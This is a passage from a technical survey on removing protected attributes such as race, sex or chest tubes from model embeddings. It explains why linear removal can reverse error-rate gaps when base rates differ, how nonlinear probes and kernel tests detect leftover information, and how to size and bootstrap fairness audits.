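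He and colleagues also prove a version for the embedding itself. Let q be the share of people who are ill, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of group 1 among the ill and the healthy. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of the ill and the healthy, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between the embedding E and the attribute Z within those two sets of people. Then

Cov(E, Z) = [(1 − q)c₀ + q c₁] + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

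The bracketed term is the linear part of the within-outcome dependence. The last term arises because the disease is more common in one group. Global removal makes the sum zero. If the ill and the healthy still have different average embeddings, the last term is not zero, so the bracketed term must cancel it.

The example with different base rates shows this cancellation. If its groups are equally large, the original score u has a bracket of 0 and a last term of 0.20. After the removal, the score u − 0.8v has a bracket of −0.17 and a last term of +0.17. Among people with the same diagnosis, the head's score was unrelated to group before the removal but is related to it afterwards. Among ill people, lower scores now predict membership of group 1 with an AUROC of 0.71.

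A better removal method cannot avoid this. SPLINCE is designed to keep the covariance between embedding and outcome, so when base rates differ, it always leaves some covariance between embedding and group within outcomes. Making the embedding fully independent of the group does not help either. Suppose disease and group are two independent coin flips, and the embedding is a single number that is 1 for people who are either ill or in group 1, but not both, and 0 for everyone else. This number is independent of the group, so no probe can predict the group from it, but the number and the diagnosis together determine the group exactly.

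### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested the consequences on CANDID-PTX, the collection of 19,237 New Zealand chest radiographs from the previous section. The outcome was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute was the presence of a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so the base rates differ widely. A pneumothorax is visible on 88% of the 1,423 radiographs with a tube and on 11% of the others.

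The researchers computed embeddings with the radiology model RAD-DINO, removed the tube direction with LEACE and trained two new heads to detect pneumothorax. One head was linear and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can learn nonlinear rules. They tested both on patients whose data had not been used for fitting.

| AUROC for pneumothorax | Before removal | After removal |
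|---|---|---|
| Linear head, all radiographs | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Linear head, untreated pneumothorax against neither finding | 0.886 | 0.808 |
| Linear head, treated pneumothorax against neither finding | 0.949 | 0.614 |
| MLP head, all radiographs | 0.918 | 0.897 |

Before removal, the linear head found treated pneumothoraces more easily than untreated ones, which fits earlier findings that such models use the tube as a shortcut. After removal, treated pneumothoraces were much harder to find than untreated ones. This reversal follows from the identity. With base rates of 88% and 11% and equal separation in both groups, the offset is −0.77d, so ill patients with a tube score only 0.23d above healthy patients without one. If the scores are bell-shaped, the AUROC of 0.808 for untreated cases implies an AUROC of 0.58 for treated cases, close to the measured 0.61.

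Pairs of patients from different groups account for 73% of the linear head's total loss. The rest comes from worse ranking within the groups. The two-number examples left this out because they held the separation constant. AUROC also fell for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The removal reversed the gap between treated and untreated cases but did not improve detection for either.

The MLP head lost only 0.021. Global guardedness restricts only the averages of linear scores, and an MLP can recover the diagnosis from patterns that no weighted sum can express. It also recovers the association with the attribute. After the removal, the AUROC of the linear head's pneumothorax score for predicting the tube dropped from 0.909 to 0.569, while the MLP's score still reached 0.880. An engineer who deploys an MLP therefore avoids most of the performance loss from linear removal but also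 loses the guarantee that removal provides for a linear head.

The experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism, but its numbers do not apply directly to race or sex. Doctors insert a chest tube to treat the disease that the head has to detect. Base rates in the experiment differ by 77 percentage points, compared with 10 between White and Black patients in the effusion data. The evidence also comes from a single pair of labels, and only 170 radiographs show a tube without a pneumothorax. He and colleagues expect that removing race or sex would affect the same kinds of pairs wherever disease rates differ, but they did not test this.

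### The same conflict in fair classification

Fair-classification researchers knew a version of this conflict before anyone applied it to direction removal. Independence, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires a classifier's output to have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means flagging the same share of each group. The fairness criterion called separation requires the output to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal TPRs and equal FPRs, which is called equalized odds.

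The share of a group that a classifier flags is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the flagged shares differ by (π₁ − π₀)(TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, in which case the classifier does no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applications.

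In their example, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 young workers. A classifier that selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in both groups satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the bank could do as well by drawing 30% of the applications at random. A useful classifier that selects 80% of the repayers and 20% of the non-repayers in each group still satisfies equalized odds, but it would select 40% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones, which violates demographic parity.

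*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the argument from averages and rates to entire distributions. The difference between the groups' score distributions equals a weighted sum of the differences within each outcome, plus the base-rate gap times the difference between positives and negatives. If the groups' distributions match both overall and within each outcome, that last product must be zero, so either the base rates are equal or positives and negatives have the same score distribution. Stronger, nonlinear removal therefore faces the same conflict as linear removal.

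Their main theorem also applies when base rates are equal. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of such fairness criteria and still violate another. Linear guardedness is similar to such a list, with one criterion for each dimension of the embedding.

Linear removal does not even guarantee demographic parity. In the example with different base rates, the groups have equal average scores after removal, but the head flags 30% of group 0 and 36% of group 1. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves a limited guarantee for heads with two output classes. If no linear classifier of a certain simplified type can predict the attribute from the embedding, such a classifier cannot predict it from the head's yes-or-no labels either. The guarantee applies to the population as a whole and does not cover error rates among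 people with the same outcome.

When a linear head has several output classes, a person's group can sometimes be inferred from the predicted label even if the group averages are equal. For example, four equally large clusters of people could lie one in each quadrant of a plane, all equally far from the centre, with group 0 in two opposite quadrants and group 1 in the other two. The group averages are then equal, but a linear head with four classes can assign a different label to each quadrant, so each label corresponds to one group. This matters for tasks with many classes, such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography.

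Even when an engineer achieves demographic parity, error rates can differ widely between groups. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) proves that the gap in true positive rate (TPR) can take any value from −1 to 1 when the classifier flags the same share of each group, even if the base rates are also equal. In one extreme case, half of each group has the outcome, and the classifier is right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about everyone in group 1. It flags half of each group, but the TPR is 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1.

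They also observed a reversal in real data. They trained models on 45,222 records from Adult, a census data set, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They used slightly altered inputs to make the models robust, and in some runs they also limited the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. Direction removal closes this same gap in a linear head.

With a limit of about 0.12, a logistic model's true positive rate (TPR) went from 17 points higher for men to 3 points higher for women, and a small neural network's went from 9 points higher for men to 9 points higher for women. The logistic result is uncertain because the gap varied by more than 3 points between the three training runs. With the tightest limit, on altered test data, the TPR was higher for women by 20 points with the logistic model and 23 points with the network.

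High incomes are more common among the men in these records, so the offset identity predicts that bringing the average predictions closer together will lower men's scores relative to those of women with the same income. Most of the change was a loss for men. In the logistic model, men's TPR fell by 16 points and women's rose by 5.

Parikh and colleagues tested full independence with a nonlinear method that matches the groups' entire distributions. They used several public data sets and, in some runs, deleted positive cases to increase the difference in base rates. On Adult, the method reduced the difference in flagged shares from 0.40 to 0.04, but their measure of the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40. On Dutch census data, the difference in flagged shares fell from 0.30 to 0.01, and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on Adult and from 0.90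 to 0.71 on the Dutch data.

On the Dutch data, the method lowered the probes' score for predicting the attribute from 0.77 to 0.52 over the whole population, but the score rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79, among people with the same outcome. Error rates depend on the information about the attribute that remains within each outcome, which most audits miss because they check the population as a whole.

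Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that demographic parity also sets a minimum on the sum of the two groups' error rates. If a classifier flags the same share r of both groups, each group's error rate is at least the difference between r and its base rate, so the two error rates add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) concludes that at least one group has an error rate of half the base-rate difference or more. For effusion rates of 27% and 17%, the two error rates would add up to at least 10 percentage points, however good the radiographs are. This bound does not apply to linear removal, which equalises average scores but not the shares that the classifier flags.

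### Are invariant representations fair?

Representations with the same distribution in every group can still produce unequal error rates. After several research teams found that radiology models encode race and sex, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) examined whether such invariant representations are desirable in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* They conclude that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

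Petersen and colleagues' simplest counterexample is breast cancer, because a classifier that diagnosed it equally often in men and women would be wrong. As in the earlier example of effusion and race, an accurate representation is related to the group, and this relation becomes stronger as the number of diseases grows. The researchers simulated two groups with randomly chosen disease rates and guessed each patient's group from the true diagnoses alone, and their guesses became more accurate as they added diseases.

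They also argue that enforcing invariance can require treating similar patients unequally. If the groups have different mixes of disease, an encoder can give them the same distribution of representations only by mapping similar patients from different groups to different representations. This happens in the two-number example. Before the removal, the head that read only u gave two people with the same u the same score. Afterwards, the person in group 1 scores 0.8 lower. Because the unequal treatment occurs when the embedding is processed, someone who inspects only the head may overlook it.

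Matching the groups separately within each outcome avoids the conflict with different base rates, but it can hide differences in severity. Suppose most ill patients in one group have a mild form of a disease, most in the other have a severe form, and both forms are labeled "ill". To make the ill patients' distributions identical, an encoder has to represent mild cases from the first group like severe cases from the second, and the head then assigns them the same risk. A similar problem arises if one group's images are harder to read, for instance because more tissue obscures the lungs. A good model should be less confident about those patients, but matching the distributions suppresses that difference.

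Petersen and colleagues add that a model that is invariant on one data set may not be on another, and that a change in disease rates is enough to break the invariance. Suppose a second hospital uses the removal map and head from the example in which the groups had different base rates. At this hospital, 20% of patients in each group are ill. The head still subtracts 0.8 for group 1, so the TPRs are still 0.84 and 0.58, but the average scores are no longer equal, at 0.4 and −0.4. Parikh and colleagues prove that invariance within each outcome survives such a change if the features of ill and healthy people in each group are distributed as before.

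These arguments mostly concern representations whose whole distribution is exactly the same across groups, a much stronger condition than the equal averages that linear removal produces. The objections about base rates and unequal treatment still apply in full to linear removal, as the offset identity shows. The objection about severity applies only in part, because a linear method that matches group averages within each outcome can leave the groups' distributions around those averages different.

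Equal representations, or at least equal predictions, make sense in some cases. Petersen and colleagues accept that demographic parity may be a reasonable goal when distributing scarce resources or prioritising patients. They think invariant representations can be useful when a model is moved to a new hospital that has no diagnostic labels yet. They also see a use for milder methods that only discourage a model from encoding group membership more strongly than necessary.

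Error rates are reliable only if the outcome labels are correct. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, that group's recorded base rate is too low, and a TPR calculated from those records leaves out the patients they missed. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it does not require these labels. They advise examining the base rates before relying on it.

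Petersen and colleagues describe a possible benefit of encoding group membership. A model that learns the relevant features from images can represent, for example, the physiological aspects of sex on a continuous scale, which might work better for patients who don't fit the usual categories. They call this a highly idealised view. As evidence, they cite the disease model of Glocker and colleagues, which encoded demographic characteristics much less strongly than a model trained to predict them.

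## Testing whether the attribute survives in nonlinear form

The guarantee in *LEACE* covers only linear predictors, so a small neural network may still recover the attribute after a clean linear removal. An auditor can test for this, but finding that the attribute survived would not by itself show that the head uses it or explain a remaining performance gap.

### How groups with equal averages can differ

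Suppose one number in the cleaned embedding follows a bell curve around 0 in both groups, with a variance of 1 in group 0 and 9 in group 1. Because both curves are centered on 0, a linear probe on this number has an AUROC of only 0.50. But values far from 0 come mostly from group 1. A rule that assigns people to group 0 between about −1.57 and 1.57, where the curves cross, and to group 1 outside that range is right for 88% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, or 74% of people if the groups are equally large. The absolute value predicts the group with an AUROC of 0.80.

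The square of the number averages 1 in group 0 and 9 in group 1, so a linear probe that receives the square as an extra input can tell the groups apart. Many nonlinear tests similarly compute new features from the embedding and compare the features' averages between groups.

Unequal spread can also affect decisions. If this number were a head's score and the threshold were 2, the head would flag 2.3% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, even though both groups have the same average score.

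Two groups can have identical embedding distributions overall and still differ among people with the same outcome. In the coin-flip (or exclusive-or) example from the previous section, the embedding is 1 for people who are either ill or in group 1, but not both. No probe trained on the whole population can predict group better than guessing. Among ill people, however, the embedding is 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1, so a probe trained only on them always predicts group correctly.

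### Multilayer probes on new people

The usual first test is to train a multilayer perceptron as the probe. He and colleagues divided people into three sets, then fitted the removal on the first, trained the probes on the second and measured AUROC on the third. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. They stopped training when AUROC stopped improving on a separate validation group, and averaged the predictions of three networks with different random starting values.

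The auditor needs to know how much better a multilayer probe does than a linear probe on the same split. Estimation error leaves some linear signal in new people's representations, and the multilayer probe can use that signal too.

In the largest comparison of this kind, He and colleagues paired facial attributes from the CelebA photographs, treating one in each pair as the outcome and the other as the protected attribute. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and set aside 161,840 photographs of 8,142 people for the main experiment. The table shows averages over 85 pairs after removal with LEACE, from the lowest to the highest of four image models.

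| Probe for the protected attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit the removal | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Multilayer, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two types, among people with the same outcome | 0.860–0.900 |

The difference between the linear and multilayer probes is much too large to come from leftover linear signal. Among people with the same outcome, the multilayer probes kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over chance after LEACE. This is strong evidence that linear removal can leave an attribute almost fully recoverable. But the attributes were features such as blond hair and eyeglasses, which are plainly visible in a photograph, so the share that survives could be quite different for race in a radiograph.

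Because the choice of probe matters, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports the highest accuracy among several nonlinear classifiers. An auditor who does this should choose the classifier on validation data, because the highest of several test scores is partly luck.

A small improvement in a probe's loss does not prove that little information about the attribute remains. Ravfogel and colleagues point out in their work on log-linear guardedness that a probe can have almost the same loss as a constant guess and still classify everyone correctly. For example, with two equally large groups, a probe that gives each person's true group a probability of 0.51 has 100% accuracy, but its logistic loss is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for the constant guess.

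### Probes among people with the same outcome

TPR and FPR are each calculated among people with the same outcome, so an auditor investigating a gap in either also needs to probe for the attribute within each outcome class. The simplest way is to train one probe on people with the disease and another on people without it.

He and colleagues instead trained a single probe with the outcome as an extra input and averaged its AUROCs over the two classes. This design can fail with a linear probe, which must use the same direction in both classes. In the exclusive-or example, a probe that gives higher scores to people with a 1 has an AUROC of 1 among healthy people and 0 among ill people. The average is 0.5, although the embedding reveals everyone's group. The auditor should report the AUROC for each class separately.

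Probes on the whole population can also mislead when outcome and attribute are strongly associated. In the chest-tube data, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After removal with LEACE, He and colleagues' best probe on RAD-DINO embeddings reached 0.804 across all patients, which the diagnosis alone could explain. But the AUROC was still 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the embeddings still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

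To judge whether such a value is above chance, He and colleagues shuffled the attribute labels within each outcome class of the probes' training data and retrained the probes. Shuffling removes any real relation, so the resulting AUROCs show what a probe can reach by chance. The limit they set was 0.523 on CelebA and 0.578 on the chest radiographs, where it was higher because each test set contained only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. An AUROC of 0.56 would therefore be clearly above chance on CelebA but within the range expected by chance on the radiographs.

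### Kernel independence tests

Kernel tests compare whole distributions without training a probe. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses these similarities to compare two groups:

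MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) notes that with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

This guarantee applies to the whole population, and with a limited sample the bandwidth matters a great deal. Saillenfest and Lemberger set it to the average distance between pairs of embeddings, which is about 2.4 in the example with variances 1 and 9. The three averages are then 0.862, 0.492 and 0.605, and MMD² is about 0.14. With a bandwidth of 30, MMD² is only about 0.00006, because a very wide Gaussian kernel responds to little except differences between group averages, which the removal has eliminated.

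The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to attributes with many values, such as age. Akbari and colleagues derive it from ordinary covariance. Adding up the squared covariances between the attribute and each number in the embedding gives a measure of linear dependence, which direction removal sets to zero. HSIC is the same sum after kernels have replaced the embedding and the attribute with much larger sets of nonlinear features. For n people, the usual estimate is

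HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

K contains the similarity between every two embeddings, L contains the similarity between every two people's attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. With Gaussian kernels, the population value of HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent. If two groups are coded as 0 and 1 and L contains the products of the codes, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² times MMD², where p is the share of group 1, so there is no need to run both tests.

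Neither estimate will be exactly zero in a sample, so the auditor needs a permutation test:

1. Compute the statistic on people whose data played no part in fitting the removal.
2. Shuffle the attribute labels among these people and compute it again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Count the shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the original. Add 1 and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

To test for dependence within outcomes, the auditor shuffles the attribute labels only among people with the same outcome. If people have several images each, all of a person's images must share one label after the shuffle.

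The test needs data from people who were not used to fit the removal. In the fitting data, the removal has made the group averages equal under the true labels but not under shuffled ones. This artificially lowers the test statistic for the true labels, so the test may miss a real difference.

A small p-value shows that some dependence exists, but not how strong it is or whether it is nonlinear. With a large enough sample, the test will detect the small linear signal that estimation error leaves behind, so the auditor needs the linear and multilayer probe results to interpret the p-value.

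### What a null result can mean

A probe's performance on new people is a lower limit on how well the attribute can be recovered from the embedding. If the probe succeeds, the attribute is in the embedding, but failure doesn't show that it is gone, because the probe may have been the wrong kind or had too little data.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to extend linear removal to nonlinear signals in word embeddings. They used a kernel to expand each embedding into a larger set of features, then trained a projection to hide gender from a linear classifier there. A neural network translated the result back into ordinary embeddings.

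Before the removal, classifiers using any of the kernels tested predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. After a removal that used a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 59%, but a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the removal used. A classifier with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% on some of the same embeddings, so an auditor who tried only that classifier would have wrongly reported that the removal was a complete success.

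Akbari and colleagues explain that the protection did not transfer because the method stops linear classifiers in the expanded space, but other classifiers can use nonlinear patterns there. Iskander and colleagues got a similar result with another nonlinear classifier, which predicted gender with 96% accuracy after kernel erasure, slightly higher than after linear removal.

Newer methods try to make the embedding fully independent of the attribute. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write that earlier nonlinear methods left it unclear whether an attribute was gone or only harder to recover. They prove a guarantee for embeddings that are exactly independent of the attribute and satisfy some further conditions. Training on a finite sample may not produce such an embedding, so they too rely on nonlinear probes and independence tests. Because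 their training minimises HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, a low HSIC on the training data would be weak evidence that the attribute is also erased for new people.

Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, delete the parts of a text embedding that matter most for predicting gender, then use a multilayer perceptron to check whether gender can still be predicted. They argue that if an attribute can't be predicted from the embedding, it doesn't influence the model's predictions. But one network's failure to predict gender doesn't establish that the embedding is independent of gender, and even independence wouldn't guarantee equal error rates (see the previous section).

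An auditor can measure how sensitive a test is by planting a known signal. For example, the auditor can triple the spread of one number in the representation for a random half of the people, then check whether the test can identify that half. If it can't, its failure to find the real attribute is only weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

Tests within outcomes have further limits. He and colleagues note that an AUROC of 0.5 among people with the same outcome is necessary for independence but not sufficient, because a stronger probe might still predict the group. Splitting the data by outcome also leaves fewer people for each test. This may be manageable with a yes-or-no diagnosis, but hardly any two people share the same value of a continuous outcome such as lung capacity, so the auditor has to group people with similar values into bins. If one group has lower values within a bin, an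 embedding that tracks only lung capacity will still predict the group. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer people, which makes real dependence harder to detect.

### Recoverable information that a head does not use

As the earlier example of coloured shapes illustrated, a head can ignore information that a probe recovers.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with short biographies. They used a linear method to remove gender from the embeddings of the language model BERT, then trained linear heads to distinguish between two professions. They also trained heads whose labels served only to reveal gender as well as possible. Across 15 pairs of professions, the ordinary heads' predictions revealed much less about gender than these labels did.

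A head with more labels can recover far more of the attribute. Heads with four to eight deliberately chosen labels recovered gender perfectly, which is consistent with the four-quadrant example in the previous section. The researchers did not report the same comparison for ordinary heads with many professions, so it is uncertain how much a realistic head would reveal.

The type of head also affects how much the score reveals about the attribute. After direction removal in the chest-tube experiment, the multilayer head's pneumothorax score still revealed whether a tube was present, while the linear head's score barely did.

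Nonlinear gender information seems to contribute to some word associations and hardly at all to others. In the kernel experiments, the researchers measured how strongly male and female names were associated with scientific and artistic fields. The association score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, including the linear one, although a neural network could still predict gender with 97% accuracy. Iskander and colleagues ran a similar test with a nonlinear method that lowered a nonlinear classifier's accuracy to 70%. The score for science and art fell to 0.19, compared with 0.77 for a linear method, but the score for mathematics and art fell only to 0.73, compared with 0.80.

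### Does a residual gap imply nonlinear dependence?

If the embedding is independent of the group among people with the same outcome, every head has the same TPR, FPR and AUROC in both groups. A gap in one of these measures, if it isn't due to chance in the test sample, therefore proves that the embedding depends on the group among people with the same outcome. But this dependence may be linear, it may be undetectable by any probe on the whole population, and removing it may not help anyone.

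Five calculated examples show that the performance gap can have little to do with the nonlinear signal. In all five, the groups have the same average embedding, so linear removal has nothing left to delete. Unless stated otherwise, half of each group is ill, disease scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for healthy people and 2 for ill people and a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the threshold is 1.

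- **Unused spread:** The embedding also contains a number unrelated to the disease, with a variance of 1 in group 0 and 9 in group 1. The best head ignores it.
- **Noisier images:** The disease score has a standard deviation of 2 in group 1, for instance because the images are harder to read.
- **Wrong labels:** Doctors have recorded a quarter of the healthy people in group 1 as ill.
- **Different base rates:** This is the example from the previous section, after removal, with disease rates of 20% and 60%.
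- **Exclusive-or:** The embedding is 1 for people who are either ill or in group 1, but not both. Group 0 makes up 90% of the population, so the head learns to treat 1 as a sign of disease.

| Example | Best AUROC for the group, everyone | Best AUROC for the group, people recorded as ill | TPR, group 0 | TPR, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused spread | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Noisier images | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
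| Wrong labels | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Different base rates | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Across the whole population, group membership is easiest to recover in the example without a gap and impossible to recover in the example with the largest gap. The gaps also have different causes. In the exclusive-or example, the same embedding means disease in one group and health in the other. In the example with different base rates, the gap comes from a linear difference between the groups' average scores within each outcome. In the example with wrong labels, the two groups' embeddings have the same distribution, and the gap comes from errors in the medical records.

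The example with noisier images is the most likely to mislead an auditor. It has a residual gap, and a nonlinear probe can recover the group, but the unequal spread is a by-product of the poor images. An engineer could equalize the spread by adding noise to group 0 until the distributions match. This would close the gap by lowering group 0's TPR to 0.69, without raising group 1's.

In other cases the suspicion is correct. If the disease is more common in group 1, a multilayer head can use the unequal spread of an otherwise irrelevant number to guess a person's group, and raise the scores of people who seem to belong to group 1. To find out whether this is happening, an auditor needs comparisons that give different results under the different explanations:

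1. Train a nonlinear probe on the head's scores as well as on the embeddings, among people with the same outcome. If it recovers the attribute only from the embeddings, the head is not using that information. In the example with unused spread, the AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.
2. Select people so that both groups have the same base rate, then repeat the removal and train a new head. In the example with different base rates, the removal would now delete only the number that records the group, and the gap would disappear.
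3. Train a separate head for each group on equally many people. This closes the gap in the exclusive-or example, where the embedding has opposite meanings in the two groups. With noisier images, group 1's own head is no better than the shared one.
4. Have specialists check a random sample of labels from each group without seeing the model's predictions. If the gap shrinks with the corrected labels, recording errors caused part of it.
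5. Remove the nonlinear signal, train a new head, and compare it with a head on embeddings that have lost the same amount of accuracy through random noise. If the gap narrows more after the targeted removal, the remaining attribute information probably contributed to it.

The control in the last comparison matters because a head's error rates become more equal across groups as its predictions approach random guessing. Akbari and colleagues found that their nonlinear removal reduced differences in TPR between writers of African-American and Standard American English in a sentiment classifier. This suggests that nonlinear information contributed to the gap in that system, but part of such an improvement can come from lost accuracy. Simai and colleagues also report better fairness results on this task, but warn that removing an attribute does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute may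 be entangled with information the task needs.

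## Measuring the remaining gap and its uncertainty

Before explaining a residual gap, an auditor needs to know how large it is, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the removal changed it. The main obstacle is usually a small sample. A test set can contain thousands of patients but only a few dozen who belong to the smaller group and have the disease, which limits how precisely the auditor can estimate that group's TPR.

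### Choosing the measure from the decision

The measure should match what people do with the head's output. If staff act whenever a score passes a threshold, the auditor needs the TPR and FPR at that threshold. If doctors read the score as a probability, calibration within each group matters most. If a hospital uses the scores only to rank patients, AUROC within each group shows how well the head does this. When both groups share one list, the auditor should also calculate how often an ill member of one group scores above a healthy member of the other. In the earlier example with different base rates, AUROC after removal was 0.92 within each group but 0.80 or 0.98 across groups, depending on which group the ill person came from.

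In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) derive the measure by asking who reads the score, what they do next and what harm each kind of error causes. For sepsis alerts, they choose the rate of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because late treatment can be fatal and too many false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones. For predictions of death in hospital, false positives also matter, since a high score can prompt a premature conversation about ending treatment.

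Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of calibration, tends to be larger in a smaller group even if the group is no worse calibrated. To calculate it, an auditor sorts patients into bins by score, takes the absolute difference between the average score and the observed frequency of the outcome in each bin, and averages the differences. Chance makes the ECE positive even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. In a perfectly calibrated bin with a true risk of 0.3, the difference averages about 0.05 with 50 patients and 0.016 with 500. To see how much of the ECE is due to chance, the auditor can simulate outcomes from the scores and calculate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated head would have in a group of that size.

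For any measure, the auditor should report each group's level as well as the gap. If TPRs start at 0.85 and 0.75, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02 whether they become 0.85 and 0.83 or 0.76 and 0.74. Hounzinhin and colleagues call a change levelling down if it narrows the gap while lowering the average outcome of at least one group. The auditor should also report the gap's sign, because removal can reverse the gap, as the offset identity predicts, and absolute values would hide a change from +0.05 to −0.05.

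### Comparing the same people before and after removal

The auditor should score the original and altered systems on the same held-out people. Suppose one group has 400 patients with an effusion, and the head catches 80% of them before the removal. Afterwards it misses 20 of those it had caught but catches 12 others, so the TPR falls to 0.78. The standard error of this change depends only on the 32 patients whose result changed, and is about 0.014. If the two systems were scored on separate sets of 400 such patients, it would be about 0.029.

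A paired bootstrap uses this advantage and also handles patients with several images:

1. Within each group, draw people at random with replacement until the sample has as many people as the original. Include all of a person's images each time that person comes up.
2. Calculate each group's TPR from the scores before removal, and again from the scores after removal.
3. Record both gaps and the change between them.
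4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded changes is the confidence interval for the change.

Resampling individual images instead of patients would make the interval too narrow. If 400 positive radiographs come from 100 patients with four each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the radiographs provide as much information as 160 independent ones. The 95% interval around a TPR of 0.8 is then ±0.06 instead of ±0.04.

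This bootstrap covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. Training adds more uncertainty. In the earlier census experiment, the gap varied by over three points between training runs. The auditor should therefore train the heads for both conditions with several random seeds, pair the runs by seed and report the spread. A regularised logistic head has a single best solution, so a new seed changes almost nothing, and the auditor should instead vary the split into training and test data.

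Any removal deletes some information, so the auditor also needs control removals that delete the same number of directions. One control deletes random directions. Another shuffles the attribute labels among people and fits the removal to the shuffled labels. The second is usually more demanding, because chance differences between shuffled groups are largest along the axes where the embeddings vary most, while a random direction may contain little that the head uses. If the real removal changes the gap no more than most of 99 control removals do, the auditor has no evidence that the attribute direction was responsible for the change.

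The report should state whether the engineer retrained the head after removing a direction, because a retrained head can compensate with other features. Testing with a frozen head shows the effect of deleting the direction from a running system. Kim and colleagues split their data by patient, retrained the head after each removal and kept its regularisation setting the same, so no other setting differed between the two conditions.

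The threshold matters just as much. In the example with different base rates, the head that read only the disease score flagged 43% of people at a threshold of 1. After the removal, it flags 33% at the same threshold, and the TPRs are 0.84 and 0.58, a gap of 26 points. If the engineer lowers the threshold to about 0.61 to flag 43% again, the TPRs are 0.92 and 0.72, a gap of 20 points. The gap therefore depends on whether the engineer adjusts the threshold after the removal, which many papers don't mention. Auditors should report both gaps, and choose any new threshold on data outside the test set.

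### How many people a gap estimate needs

The standard error of a TPR gap depends on the numbers of positives, n₀ and n₁:

SE = √[ TPR₀(1 − TPR₀)/n₀ + TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/n₁ ]

If both TPRs are 0.8, with 80 positives in one group and 400 in the other, the standard error of the gap is 0.049 and the 95% interval is about ±0.10. Even unlimited positives in the larger group would only narrow the interval to about ±0.09. To reach ±0.03, an auditor needs about 1,370 positives in each group. At the 17% effusion rate in the earlier X-ray data, finding that many among Black patients takes about 8,000 radiographs, all from different patients.

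Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning the whole sample. For each group, let σ² be TPR(1 − TPR) divided by the base rate. Dividing by the base rate accounts for the people without the disease, whom the auditor has to recruit but can't use for the TPR. If the auditor expects a gap τ and would tolerate a gap U, the smallest total sample is

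n = [ (1.96 + 0.84)(σ₀ + σ₁) / (τ − U) ]²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The formula assumes that the auditor divides the sample between the groups in proportion to σ₀ and σ₁.

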